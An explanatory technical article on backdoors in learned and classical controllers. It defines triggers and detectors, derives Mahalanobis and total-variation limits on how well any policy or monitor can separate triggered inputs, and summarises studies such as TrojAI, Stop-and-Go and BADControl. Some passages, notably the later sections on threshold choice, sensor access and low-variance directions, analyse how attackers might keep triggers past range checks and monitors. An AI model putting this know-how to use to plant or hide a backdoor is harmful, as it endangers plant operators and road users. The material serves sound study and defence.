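# Backdoor triggers spread across many sensor variables, and how well trojan detectors find them

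## Backdoored controllers, triggers and trojan detectors

A learned controller is a neural network that reads a list of sensor values many times a second and outputs an action, such as a motor torque, a valve opening or a heater setting. The list is called the state, written s, and each number in it is a state variable. The function from state to action is the policy. Engineers usually train policies by reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions, mostly in a simulator, a reward function scores the results, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights until the average score is high. Nobody writes down the rule that links, for example, pressure to valve opening, and engineers cannot check that rule by reading the trained weights.

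A backdoored policy behaves normally until its input contains a secret pattern, the trigger, and then switches to behaviour that an attacker chose. The literature uses "backdoor" and "trojan" for the same thing. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, describe a backdoored policy as two policies in one network, a competent one that acts on ordinary states and a failing one that takes over on triggered states.

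In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) trained networks to drive a small simulated three-wheeled car to a green circle while avoiding a red one. The policy reads a lidar, which measures distances all around the car, and sets the drive of two wheels. The trigger is a pair of moving blocks that stay at a fixed distance and angle from the car. Backdoored policies reached the green circle in 98% of clean episodes (full runs without the trigger), compared with 99% for honestly trained policies. When the trigger was present, the backdoored policies drove to the red circle in 98% of episodes. Testing only clean episodes would not have revealed the backdoor.

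### How a backdoor gets into a controller

The simplest way to plant a backdoor in a controller is through its supplier. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) assume that an attacker, such as a malicious employee, can tamper with the training environment and the reward. They also assume that the user receives the finished network and a clean copy of the environment, knows nothing about the trigger, and lacks the resources to retrain.

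*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) is the final report on TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020 to find trojans in models bought from outside suppliers. Contracted teams wrote detectors, and government testers ran them on withheld models. These models were part of a collection of 19,264 networks, roughly half of which carried trojans. Four rounds used reinforcement-learning agents, which made up about a tenth of all the networks. Only one of these rounds, with 240 networks and the lidar car described above, had continuous actions.

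A buyer who trains in-house can still be attacked through the simulator. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a doctored simulator and takes no further part in the training. The victim supplies the task and the reward function, and the attacker can neither see nor change the rewards. Earlier attacks needed access to the rewards. Rathbun and colleagues implanted backdoors without it in continuous-control tasks and Atari games, and they report the first such backdoor to transfer from a simulator to a physical robot.

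The third way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. According to Reese and colleagues, this is the most common method in the attack literature, although an attacker with access to the weights can also edit them directly. A reinforcement-learning controller produces its own training data by acting in an environment, so the data and the simulator are hard to separate. If a controller learns from recorded plant logs, an attacker can poison the data in the more familiar way, by altering the records.

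### The trigger formula

Vyas and colleagues give the usual formula for a triggered state:

(1 − m)∘s + m∘Δ

The sign ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The mask m has one entry per state variable, each either 0 or 1, and Δ holds the trigger values. A trigger value replaces the true reading only where the mask is 1. Guo and Huang print the same formula with the mask reversed, so that a 1 marks an untouched variable, which matters when comparing trigger sizes between papers.

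The toy plant in this example is a heated tank with five sensors. Each normal range in the table extends three standard deviations either side of the mean, and all five true readings equal their means.

| State variable | Normal range | True reading | With compact trigger | With distributed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure (bar) | 4.4 to 5.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| Temperature (°C) | 74 to 86 | 80 | 80 | 78 |
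| Inflow (l/min) | 27 to 33 | 30 | 30 | 31 |
| Outflow (l/min) | 27 to 33 | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Level (m) | 1.35 to 1.65 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.45 |

The compact trigger has the mask (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and moves one variable by six standard deviations. The distributed trigger has the mask (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and moves every variable by one standard deviation, a third of the way to its limit. These small shifts can still add up to a strong signal inside the policy.

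The formula suits a compact trigger better than a distributed one. With a mask of all ones and fixed values in Δ, the policy would receive the same five numbers whatever the tank was doing. Vyas and colleagues also give a looser form, s + β, in which the trigger adds an offset to the true state. Here β would be (+0.2, −2, +1, −1, −0.05), and the policy would still receive information about the tank. The two forms give the same readings for the state in the table but differ for other states. If the true pressure were 5.5 bar, the offset would push the reading to 5.7, over the limit. An additive distributed trigger therefore stays in range only while the plant runs far enough inside its limits to leave room for the offsets.

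### Three properties that people run together

Words like "subtle" and "stealthy" don't distinguish between how many variables a trigger changes, whether each changed variable stays within its own range, and whether the combination of values is normal. Published triggers that are alike in one of these respects can differ in the others.

In a grid-world task, Ashcraft and colleagues made a trigger by adding a constant between 20 and 200 to every entry of the observation, whose entries normally run from 0 to 10. This pushes every variable out of range, so a simple range check would catch it. TrojAI's image rounds included colour filters that also change every pixel, but a sepia photograph is still a plausible input. *Angel or Demon* (2026) instead lists triggers for simulated robots that each fix one sensor variable: a body angle of 5 for a hopping robot, a torso speed of −5 for a running one,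 and a reading of 0 from the force sensor in a lunar lander's left leg. The lunar lander trigger would pass a range check, because 0 is the correct reading for a leg in the air.

Whether a combination is normal depends on how the variables move together. Suppose inflow and outflow in the toy tank have a correlation of 0.95 because a level regulator keeps them matched. Each has a standard deviation of 1 l/min, so the variance of the gap between them is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 0.32 l/min. A reading of 31 in and 31 out is normal. The distributed trigger gives 31 in and 29 out, a gap of 2 l/min, or 6.3 standard deviations. Each flow is still normal on its own, so a range check cannot tell the two readings apart, but a monitor that uses the correlation can.

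### In-distribution and out-of-distribution triggers

Ashcraft and Karra (2021) formally defined the distinction in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*. Let Ω be the set of observations that the unmodified environment can produce. A trigger is in-distribution if its pattern lies inside Ω. They call a trigger outside Ω simple, and later work calls it out-of-distribution. In one of their examples, the state in the Atari game Breakout has four variables (ball speed, ball direction, ball location and player location), and the trigger is a particular combination of the three ball values.

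For an attacker, the two kinds of trigger differ mostly in the access they require. An out-of-distribution trigger usually requires someone to alter the signal between the sensor and the network, which Ashcraft and colleagues consider unrealistic for most systems. An attacker can set off an in-distribution trigger by changing the target's surroundings, for instance by driving two vehicles alongside it. But the same pattern may also occur by chance, perhaps during acceptance tests. Rathbun and colleagues require triggered states to have no overlap with normal ones, so their triggers are always out-of-distribution.

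The line between in-distribution triggers and others is less firm than the definition suggests. Vyas and colleagues call a trigger in-distribution when it fits the expected data but relies on conditions that are exceedingly rare in nature. Their example is a missing tile in Breakout that the game's mechanics never produce, which places it outside Ω by Ashcraft and Karra's definition. The two blocks that flank the lidar car are hard to classify for a different reason, because any single snapshot of them could arise by chance but a long run of such snapshots almost certainly could not. Ashcraft and colleagues count this trigger as in-distribution because their policies take one snapshot at a time as input, and they concede that nobody has yet defined the term rigorously.

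With continuous sensors, membership of Ω is a weak test, because noise makes almost any nearby combination of readings possible in principle. The combination's rarity matters more. In the toy tank, with normally distributed flows, inflow would exceed outflow by 2 l/min or more in about one reading in eight billion, or roughly once in 25 years at ten independent readings a second. The distributed trigger is then technically in-distribution, but a monitor that tests the right combination can still flag it easily.

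Some triggers do not fit the formula. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes instant triggers, which appear in a single state, from sequential triggers, which span several steps. Guo and Huang treat backdoors set off by another agent's actions as a separate case. The distributed triggers defined above are instant.

### What detectors examine

Some detectors examine only the live inputs. A monitor sits between the sensors and the policy and tests each state before the policy acts on it. The simplest test is a range check. A slightly more complex one is an energy test, which sums the squared standardised deviations of all variables. Sanitisers also work on the live inputs, but instead of raising an alarm as a monitor does, they alter the state by removing any component that lies in directions along which clean data hardly varies.

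Trigger inversion tests a model before deployment. The detector searches the input space for a change that makes the policy misbehave, and flags the model as suspicious if a very small change is enough. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, though it requires a lot of computation.

Other methods inspect the network's internals. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters and needs no inputs, while activation monitors, such as the one Vyas and colleagues built, track the internal neurons as the controller runs. The remaining methods examine the controller's actions. Guo and Huang fit a statistical model to state-action pairs from clean runs and flag any new pair on which the model is unusually uncertain.

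The defences an operator can use depend on their access to the controller. Guo and Huang set aside several earlier defences because those methods need the agent's internal parameters, its value network (a second network that estimates future reward) or a complete episode to produce a result. A plant operator with a sealed controller can monitor its inputs and actions but cannot analyse its weights, and a result that arrives at the end of an episode is too late to stop a valve from opening.

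### How to score an attack and a detector

The activation rate is the share of triggered inputs or episodes in which the backdoor behaviour appears. Most papers call it attack success rate. With only a few discrete actions, it can be counted directly. A continuous controller almost never outputs exactly the attacker's target action, so Rathbun and colleagues measure the expected distance between the target and the action taken, where distance is the largest error in any component. Reporting a rate instead requires choosing a tolerance, and a looser tolerance makes the attack look more successful.

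The false activation rate is the share of clean inputs on which a backdoored policy shows the backdoor behaviour by accident. It differs from the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean cases that a detector flags. In a maze task with coloured walls, Ashcraft and colleagues found that backdoored agents often misbehaved on patterns that merely resembled the trigger.

Most detectors produce a score, and the user picks a threshold above which a case is flagged. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is the share of bad cases flagged when the threshold is set to flag, say, 3% of clean ones. At that setting, the activation monitor of Vyas and colleagues caught up to 92% of triggered episodes in a grid-world game. But if one episode in a thousand carried a trigger, about 97 of every 100 alarms would be false. It also matters whether the false-alarm rate is measured per episode or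 per state. A monitor that tests ten states a second with a false-alarm rate of 1% per state raises 360 false alarms an hour.

AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. TrojAI began with cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident errors, and changed to AUC after teams had put much of their effort into adjusting their stated probabilities. For a plant operator, AUC has the drawback of including thresholds nobody would use, and two detectors with the same AUC can differ widely at the one false-alarm rate the operator will tolerate. AUC figures also need care when compared across detector families, because TrojAI detectors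 judge whether a whole model contains a trojan, while input monitors judge whether a trigger is present in a single state or episode.

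## How small deviations add up to a strong signal

The distributed trigger in the tank moved each of five readings by one standard deviation, an ordinary amount for any of them. A policy can still respond to it strongly, because each unit in the first layer of a typical neural policy multiplies every state variable by a weight and adds the results. The shifts can reinforce one another in that sum, while the random noise from the separate sensors partly cancels.

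### A weighted sum of many sensors

Write w₁, w₂ and so on up to w_d for the weights on d state variables. The weighted sum, w·s, is a linear readout of the state. If a trigger shifts variable i by δᵢ, the readout moves by w·δ = w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d. Suppose no variable may move by more than ε. The readout then moves furthest when every shift has the full size ε and the same sign as its weight, which gives

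ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) used this sum to explain why very small changes to an input can make an honestly trained model err. Even with a fixed limit on the change to each variable, the change in the sum can grow in proportion to the number of variables. These changes have to exploit the weights the model already has. A backdoor attacker has an easier task, because training on triggered data can shape the weights to fit the trigger.

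How much a shift in the readout matters depends on how much the readout normally varies. If the variables are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their noise is independent, the variance of the readout is w₁² + … + w_d². If all the weights equal 1, the trigger shifts the readout by εd and the noise has a standard deviation of √d, so the signal-to-noise ratio is εd/√d = ε√d.

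An invented plant, larger than the tank, has 100 standardised sensors with independent, normally distributed noise, and the trigger shifts each sensor upwards by 0.7 standard deviations. The figures here are calculated from the formulas given, not taken from a published experiment. With a weight of 0.1 on every sensor, the readout moves by 100 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 7, and its noise has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.01) = 1, so the combined signal is 7 standard deviations. An attacker restricted to one sensor would have to shift it by 7 standard deviations to get the same signal, far beyond a normal range of 3. With 400 sensors, a shift of 0.35 standard deviations in each would give the same signal.

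This arithmetic is exact for the sum that a first-layer unit receives, but it does not predict how a whole network responds. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted but proposed a rival. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation's main assumption, that a network behaves linearly in a small region around an input. The networks it tested were markedly non-linear even over small changes, and more so in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The ε√d rule is best read as a measure of how much signal is available to a policy, whose response to that signal depends on its later layers.

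### The limit on linear readouts

Real sensors are rarely independent, and the weights need not be equal. The general case uses the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each variable and the covariance of each pair. A readout with weights w has variance wᵀΣw. A short derivation gives the largest signal-to-noise ratio that a given trigger δ can produce, whatever weights the policy has.

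First rewrite the movement of the readout by inserting a square root of Σ and its inverse, which cancel:

w·δ = (Σ^½ w)·(Σ^−½ δ)

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that the product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths. Applied to the two brackets and squared, it gives

(w·δ)² ≤ (wᵀΣw)(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Dividing both sides by the variance of the readout leaves

(w·δ)² / (wᵀΣw) ≤ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

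The left side is the squared signal-to-noise ratio. The right side is the square of the trigger's Mahalanobis length, which measures the deviation relative to the normal variances and correlations of all the variables. This length limits how well any linear readout can separate triggered from clean inputs. The two sides are equal when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, which is the trigger corrected for normal variation. Signal-processing engineers call this readout a matched filter.

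In the toy plant, Σ is the identity matrix and the trigger's length is √(100 × 0.7²) = 7. The equal-weight readout reaches this limit, so no other weights would do better. The compact trigger, which moves one sensor by 7, has the same length. By this measure the two are equally easy for a policy to read, although a range check would catch only the compact one.

### The limit on any policy

A deep network isn't restricted to weighted sums, so the question is whether a cleverer readout could escape the limit. Let A be the set of inputs on which a given policy shows the backdoor behaviour. A triggered input falls in A with a probability equal to the activation rate, and a clean input with a probability equal to the false activation rate. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one set. Since A is one such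 set,

activation rate − false activation rate ≤ total variation distance

This holds for a network of any depth, and also for a monitor if the detection and false-alarm rates replace the two activation rates. The policy and the monitor receive the same evidence, but the attacker has trained the policy to respond to the trigger's direction, while the monitor has to find that direction or detect the trigger without knowing it.

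For normally distributed data and an additive trigger of Mahalanobis length L, the total variation distance between clean and triggered data is exactly 2Φ(L/2) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The best detector is then a matched filter, a linear readout with its threshold halfway between the clean and triggered means, so a deep network can't do better. For a short trigger, the distance is about 0.4L, which agrees with a bound proved in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017). *Private High-Dimensional Hypothesis Testing* (2022) gives a looser general rule that the distance grows in proportion to L until L is about 1 and then levels off.

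Shifting one sensor of the toy plant by 0.7 gives a distance of 0.27. A policy that used only this sensor and reacted to 90% of triggered inputs would also react to at least 63% of clean ones. With all 100 sensors together, the distance is 0.9995, so a backdoor could fire almost always with the trigger and almost never without it. How often it misfires depends on the policy's threshold.

Converting Mahalanobis length to total variation distance this way assumes that the data are normal. If a valve-position sensor reports only whole percentages, a shift of half a percent might be tiny in standard deviations, but it produces readings that never occur in clean operation, so the total variation distance is 1. A trigger that replaces the readings with fixed values has a similar effect, because it removes the noise. If a trigger changes only the amount of noise, the clean and triggered data have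 different covariance matrices. *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean* (2018) notes that no closed formula is known for the general case, and derives upper and lower bounds within a constant factor of each other.

The limit also applies to the policy's whole input, which may include more than one state. If a policy takes ten successive states as input, with independent noise in each, a trigger that persists through all ten has √10 (about 3.2) times the length it has in one state. A trigger with a small length in each state is therefore hard to distinguish from noise only for a policy without memory.

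### When sensors move together

In most plants, the same causes affect many sensors. When the load rises, for example, temperatures, flows and pressures may all rise a little. Suppose every pair of sensors in the toy plant has a correlation of 0.1, so low that a scatter plot of any two would look like an almost round cloud.

If all 100 sensors again shift upwards by 0.7, the equal-weight sum still moves by 70, but its variance rises from 100 to 1,090 because each of the 9,900 ordered pairs of sensors adds a covariance of 0.1. The standard deviation is now about 33, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 70/33, or about 2.1. By symmetry, no other weighting gives a higher ratio, so the Mahalanobis length of the trigger has fallen from 7 to about 2.1.

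The fall occurs because correlation makes the average of all the sensors vary more. With independent noise, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a shift of 0.7 stands out clearly. With correlated noise, the sensors drift up and down together, and the standard deviation of the average rises to about 0.33. A uniform shift then looks like the plant running slightly high, which often happens in normal operation.

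Alternating signs have the opposite effect. Suppose the trigger raises 50 sensors by 0.7 and lowers the other 50 by 0.7. The useful readout subtracts the second group from the first. It also moves by 70, but the shared drift cancels and the variance is only 90. The ratio is 70/9.5, or about 7.4, slightly more than with independent noise. Each reading moves as much as before, but sensors that normally drift together now move in opposite directions.

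| Trigger in the toy plant | Correlation of each pair | Mahalanobis length | Greatest possible gap between activation and false activation rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor up by 0.7 (policy sees only this sensor) | 0 | 0.7 | 27 points |
| All 100 up by 0.7 | 0 | 7.0 | 99.95 points |
| All 100 up by 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 71 points |
| 90 up and 10 down by 0.7 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 98 points |
| 50 up and 50 down by 0.7 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 99.98 points |

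The uniform shift is unusual because nearly every other pattern of signs breaks the correlation. Reversing only ten of the 100 signs more than doubles the length, and a pattern with signs chosen by coin toss typically has a length of about 7.3. An attacker who wants to hide in the common variation therefore has few patterns to choose from.

Adding sensors increases the uniform trigger's length only up to a limit. For d sensors with pairwise correlation ρ, the length is ε√d / √(1 + (d − 1)ρ), which approaches ε/√ρ as d grows. With ε = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 2.2, and the length is already close to it at 100 sensors. The ε√d rule therefore fails for a shift that resembles the common drift, even when the correlation is small. For the alternating pattern, the length is ε√d / √(1 − ρ), which keeps growing with √d.

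### Directions in which clean data hardly vary

The length measures how well a policy could detect a trigger, but training might not find the weights needed to do so. Two theoretical studies of poisoned classifiers suggest that it tends to. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) analysed training data in which a fixed share of the examples carry the same additive shift and the attacker's label. They call an attack successful if, as the amount of training data grows, the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered data falls as fast as a clean model's error. For normally distributed data, they prove that a shift of a given size is most effective along the direction of lowest variance. Even in that direction, the shift must exceed a minimum size, whose square grows with the logarithm of the number of training examples.

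Wang, Kundu and colleagues prove that if the clean data do not vary in some direction, a shift of any size in that direction succeeds, so there is no minimum. For example, two displays might show the same pressure signal. Their difference is always zero in the clean data, so even a slight disagreement between them has infinite Mahalanobis length.

A small simulation in the same work agrees with the theory but does not isolate the effect of variance. It used two classes of points in a plane, with a variance of 3 along one axis and 0.5 along the other, and tried shifts of three sizes at five angles. The error on triggered inputs was lowest when the shift was along the low-variance axis. However, that axis was also perpendicular to the line between the class centres, so a shift along it did not move points towards either class.

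Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, studied models with about as many features as training examples, and for squared-error loss they derived a formula for what training learns. Let v be the trigger direction, α its strength in the training data and C the covariance matrix of the clean data within each class. The model's learned weight along v is approximately

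aα / (b + cα²)

where a, b and c do not depend on α. The direction of the trigger enters only through the quantity vᵀ(λI + τC)⁻¹v, in which λ is the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and τ is a positive number that the fit determines. Without λ this would be the squared Mahalanobis length of v, up to a constant factor. The learned weight always increases with this quantity, so at a fixed strength the lowest-variance direction again gives the most effective trigger. Flynn and colleagues found the same pattern in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained to tell apart two classes of small photographs.

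The formula also shows why a stronger training trigger can weaken a backdoor. The learned weight rises with α up to √(b/c) and then declines, because examples with a very strong trigger are so easy to classify that training on them no longer increases the weights. As α approaches zero, so does the weight. The result about shifts of any size assumes a learner flexible enough to separate the shifted points however close they lie, but a penalty on large weights prevents a linear model from amplifying a very faint trigger.

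Both theories concern classifiers with fixed, labelled training data, and neither study tested a reinforcement-learning policy.

### A traffic controller that reacts to speeds and gaps

An experiment in traffic control comes closer to the case of a plant. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) built backdoors triggered by combinations of vehicle speeds and positions. The controller drives one automated car among human drivers on a simulated ring road 230 metres long. Human drivers on such a road produce stop-and-go waves without any outside cause, and a well-trained automated car can smooth them out. The clean controller did this in about 50 seconds. On the single-lane road, it observes only its own car and the car in front.

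The attacker in this study has the clean controller and genuine data, retrains the controller on both genuine and triggered examples, and supplies it to the user. Later, the attacker activates the trigger by driving in front of the automated car at a chosen speed and distance, without tampering with any sensor. One version of the backdoor makes the automated car brake and accelerate so that congestion returns. The other makes it hit the attacker's car so that the attacker can claim on the victim's insurance.

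The retrained controller performed almost as well as the clean one in normal traffic. Its average cumulative reward was 468.198, about 0.2% below the clean controller's 469.210, and the largest drop that Wang, Sarkar and colleagues report is 1%. With the trigger, the car crashed in all 20 simulated traffic situations they tried. The clean controller braked in the same circumstances and avoided the collision. A penalty on large weights did not prevent the backdoor, but they tested this in only a single demonstration with one penalty strength.

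Wang, Sarkar and colleagues also used the Mahalanobis distance to check that their triggers would not stand out. They report a distance of 15.48 for the centre of the congestion trigger and 8.8 for the centre of the crash trigger, with 99% of genuine data lying within 26.98. These figures are probably squared distances. In any data set, the average squared distance from the mean equals the number of variables, which is three here (two speeds and a gap). If the figures were not squared, the 1% of points beyond 26.98 would be enough to raise that average above 7. If they are squared, the actual distances are 3.9 for the congestion trigger, 3.0 for the crash trigger and 5.2 for the threshold.

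Even so, the threshold is high. For three normally distributed variables, the 99% limit on the squared distance would be 11.3, and the congestion trigger would fail that test. It passes because the genuine traffic data have much heavier tails than a normal distribution with the same covariance. A single ellipsoid around such data includes regions where genuine readings may be rare, and a trigger can fall in one of them.

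Two detectors that look for poisoned training examples also failed to separate the 800 trigger samples from the 80,000 genuine ones. Spectral signatures searches the network's internal representation for examples that stand out along its main direction of variation. Activation clustering divides the internal activations into two groups and checks whether they separate cleanly enough to suggest poisoning. Its score for how well two groups fit was 0.75 with the poisoned data and 0.74 without it.

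The study provides little evidence about distributed triggers, because with three variables the factor √d is only 1.7. The triggers work because the network has learned a small region of a three-dimensional space, not because many faint shifts add up.

### Limiting how far a controller amplifies a signal

Deviations can also add up over time, as small pushes do on a swing. *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) presents a backdoor of this kind for two classical controllers that contain no neural network. A PID controller reacts to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. An LQR controller multiplies the measured state by a fixed matrix, chosen to keep a weighted total of errors and control effort low. Manufacturers often tune both from recorded data, and the attacker can alter part of those records. The trigger is a slow oscillation in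 the sensor readings, which the attacker causes by driving unevenly ahead of the victim or by placing patches on the road.

In simulated cruise control, the stronger manoeuvres caused a crash in every run with a backdoored controller. The gentler ones caused a crash in 33% of runs with the backdoored PID controller and 78% with the backdoored LQR controller. Cars with clean controllers never crashed. In lane keeping, the backdoored cars crossed the lane marking by 62% (PID) and 43% (LQR) of their width, while the clean cars only touched it.

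The backdoor changes the H∞ norm, the largest factor by which the complete system amplifies an oscillation at any frequency. Like the best linear readout in the toy plant, this norm gives the largest effect that an input of fixed size can have. A defender can limit this maximum without knowing which frequency the attacker chose. Burbano and colleagues tried two ways of limiting the norm, both applied while the engineers tune the controller.

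Regularisation is the simpler defence. The table gives each poisoned controller's largest gain in decibels, with the equivalent amplification factor in brackets. The figures with regularisation are the lowest obtained with penalty weights from 0.01 to 100.

| Task | Controller | Largest gain without regularisation | Largest gain with regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | PID | 3.3 dB (1.5) | 0.93 dB (1.1) |
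| Cruise control | LQR | 14.31 dB (5.2) | 14.31 dB (5.2) |
| Lane keeping | PID | 7.96 dB (2.5) | 3.67 dB (1.5) |
| Lane keeping | LQR | 5.44 dB (1.9) | 0 dB (1.0) |

The paper is inconsistent about the lane-keeping LQR controller, since an appendix gives its gain before regularisation as 7.96 dB. The failure in cruise control is explained by where the penalty is applied. PID tuning penalises the controller's three parameters directly, and a heavy enough penalty drives all of them to zero. This removes the backdoor but leaves a controller that does nothing, and the comparison of gains does not include how well the controllers still tracked their targets. LQR tuning penalises intermediate quantities, so the next step can still produce a controller with a sharp peak at one frequency.

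The second defence, robust optimisation, is for LQR controllers and limits the gain directly. If the attacker changed no recorded value by more than ε, the true records lie within ε of the poisoned ones. The defender therefore looks for the controller that performs best on the data as received while keeping its gain below a chosen limit γ for every set of records within that distance. Burbano and colleagues use a result from control theory, the matrix S-lemma, to turn these infinitely many conditions into a single matrix inequality that standard software can handle. They first replace the set of possible alterations with a somewhat larger one that is easier to describe, which makes the method more cautious than necessary.

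If the calculation finds a solution, the gain is guaranteed to stay below γ for any alteration up to ε. In the cruise-control test, where regularisation had no effect, the robust controller removed the resonance and responded to other frequencies almost exactly as the clean controller did. The guarantee depends on a linear model of the vehicle, and it does not hold if the attacker changed the records by more than the defender's estimate of ε.

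Neither defence carries over directly to a neural policy with many sensors, where a limit on gain would be harder to accept. In the toy plant with independent noise, suppose a defender limits the policy's response in proportion to the Mahalanobis length of a change in the readings, so that the trigger, which has length 7, can't quite cause a harmful response. A genuine disturbance of two standard deviations could then produce at most two-sevenths of the harmful response. This may be acceptable for a heater that needs only gentle corrections, but not for a controller that must sometimes respond with full force to a modest change.

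## What spreading a trigger costs the attacker

A trigger's Mahalanobis length limits how reliably any policy can respond to it. In practice, the backdoor's reliability also depends on the threshold (the readout level at which the policy switches to the backdoor behaviour) and on whether the whole trigger reaches the policy. A distributed trigger relies on many sensors, so it can arrive incomplete in more ways.

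### A threshold in the toy plant

In the plant with 100 independent sensors, the trigger raises every reading by 0.7 standard deviations. The readout then has a mean of 7 instead of 0, and its standard deviation is 1 with or without the trigger. For a threshold t,

false activation rate = 1 − Φ(t)

activation rate = Φ(7 − t)

With t = 4.75, the backdoor fires on about 99% of triggered readings and on about one clean reading in a million. At ten readings a second, that is about one false activation every 27 hours, lasting a tenth of a second. A real policy's action changes more gradually than it would with a sharp threshold, but the same trade-off applies.

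If the attacker controls only k of the 100 sensors, the other sensors still add noise to the readout but don't shift its mean. The mean therefore falls to 0.07k, and the activation rate becomes Φ(0.07k − t).

| Sensors the attacker controls | Mean of the readout | Activation rate with threshold 4.75 | Activation rate with threshold 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0 | 98.8% | 99.98% |
| 90 | 6.3 | 93.9% | 99.7% |
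| 80 | 5.6 | 80.2% | 98.2% |
| 70 | 4.9 | 56.0% | 91.9% |
| 60 | 4.2 | 29.1% | 75.8% |
| 50 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 50.0% |

Losing 30 sensors cuts the activation rate from about 99% to about 56%. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 would raise the rate to 92%, but the backdoor would then misfire on one clean reading in 4,300, about eight times an hour. An attacker who expects to lose the 30 sensors can instead shift each of the remaining 70 by one standard deviation. That restores the readout to 7 and keeps every reading well inside its normal range, but the trigger's Mahalanobis length grows from 7 to 8.4, which makes the trigger easier for a monitor to detect.

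The rates in the table are per reading, and an attacker can hold the trigger for many readings. If each reading has a 56% chance of setting off the backdoor and the noise is independent, the chance that five readings in a row fail to trigger it is below 2%. Losing sensors therefore does little to stop an attack that needs only one bad command, but it does more against one that needs sustained control, because the policy keeps switching back to normal behaviour.

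If a compact trigger moves one sensor by 7 and the policy reads only that sensor, it activates 98.8% of the time when the attacker can reach the sensor and almost never otherwise. If each sensor independently has a 10% chance of being out of reach, the compact trigger works 89% of the time and the distributed one 94%, because the distributed trigger usually loses only about a tenth of its sensors. If the chance is 30%, the compact trigger does better, working 69% of the time compared with 56% for the distributed one.

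Correlation between sensors makes the attacker's choice harder. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the uniform upward shift is only 2.1 long. If the attacker still allows at most one false activation per million readings, the trigger works only 0.4% of the time. Raising that to 90% would make the backdoor misfire on one clean reading in five. The distributed trigger that blends in best with normal operation is therefore almost useless against a policy that receives one state at a time.

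### Access, drift, filtering and feedback

The effort needed to reach 100 sensors depends on how they are connected. If all the signals pass through one gateway, a single intrusion may be enough, but if the attacker has to tamper with each instrument by hand, the work grows with every sensor. Published attacks often assume limited access. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a backdoor in models that forecast many variables at once and allows the attacker to alter only a few input variables, which might be done by tampering with meters, falsifying readings in transit or compromising an upstream data source. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) uses measured features of program files instead, and describes 17 of them as controllable "with relative ease".

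An attacker can also change several readings at once by changing the physical surroundings, as with the blocks beside the lidar car, but physics limits which combinations are possible. In the five-sensor tank, the distributed trigger needs a higher inflow and a lower outflow. Opening a valve upstream would raise the inflow, but the level regulator would raise the outflow to match, so the attacker would have to alter the sensor signals directly.

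Sensors also drift between calibrations. If each of the 100 sensors develops an independent error of about 0.2 standard deviations, the errors mostly cancel and the readout moves by about 0.2. Shared errors add up, so if hot weather makes every sensor read 0.2 too low, the readout falls by 2 and the activation rate drops to 60%. If every sensor reads 0.2 too high, the backdoor fires on one clean reading in about 340, or once every 34 seconds. The same shared error would move the compact trigger's single-sensor readout by only 0.2.

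Many controllers smooth their inputs. Suppose the plant averages each sensor over the last ten readings, and the noise is independent from one reading to the next. A trigger that appears in only one reading then shifts the averaged readout by 0.7, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, so the signal falls from 7 standard deviations to 2.2. If the attacker holds the trigger for all ten readings, the shift returns to 7 while the noise stays at 0.32, and the trigger stands out more than it would without smoothing. Smoothing therefore weakens brief triggers but strengthens persistent ones, whether compact or distributed. Subtracting each sensor's long-run average weakens persistent triggers instead, because it gradually removes a constant offset.

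Feedback is harder for the attacker to predict. When the controller reacts to an additive trigger, the plant's state changes, and so do the true readings to which the trigger is added. If the backdoor action lowers every reading by 0.3 standard deviations, the readout falls by 3 and the activation rate drops to 23%. If the action instead raises every reading by 0.5 standard deviations, the readout stays at 5 after the attacker removes the trigger, and the backdoor still fires on 60% of readings. A compact trigger that replaces one reading with a fixed value avoids this problem if the policy responds only to that reading.

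The lidar car shows how an attacker might deal with feedback. The two blocks had to move with the car as it drove towards the red circle, so Ashcraft and colleagues controlled their motion in the simulator. An attacker on a real road would need two vehicles that could keep pace with the car.

### Four environments with very different training results

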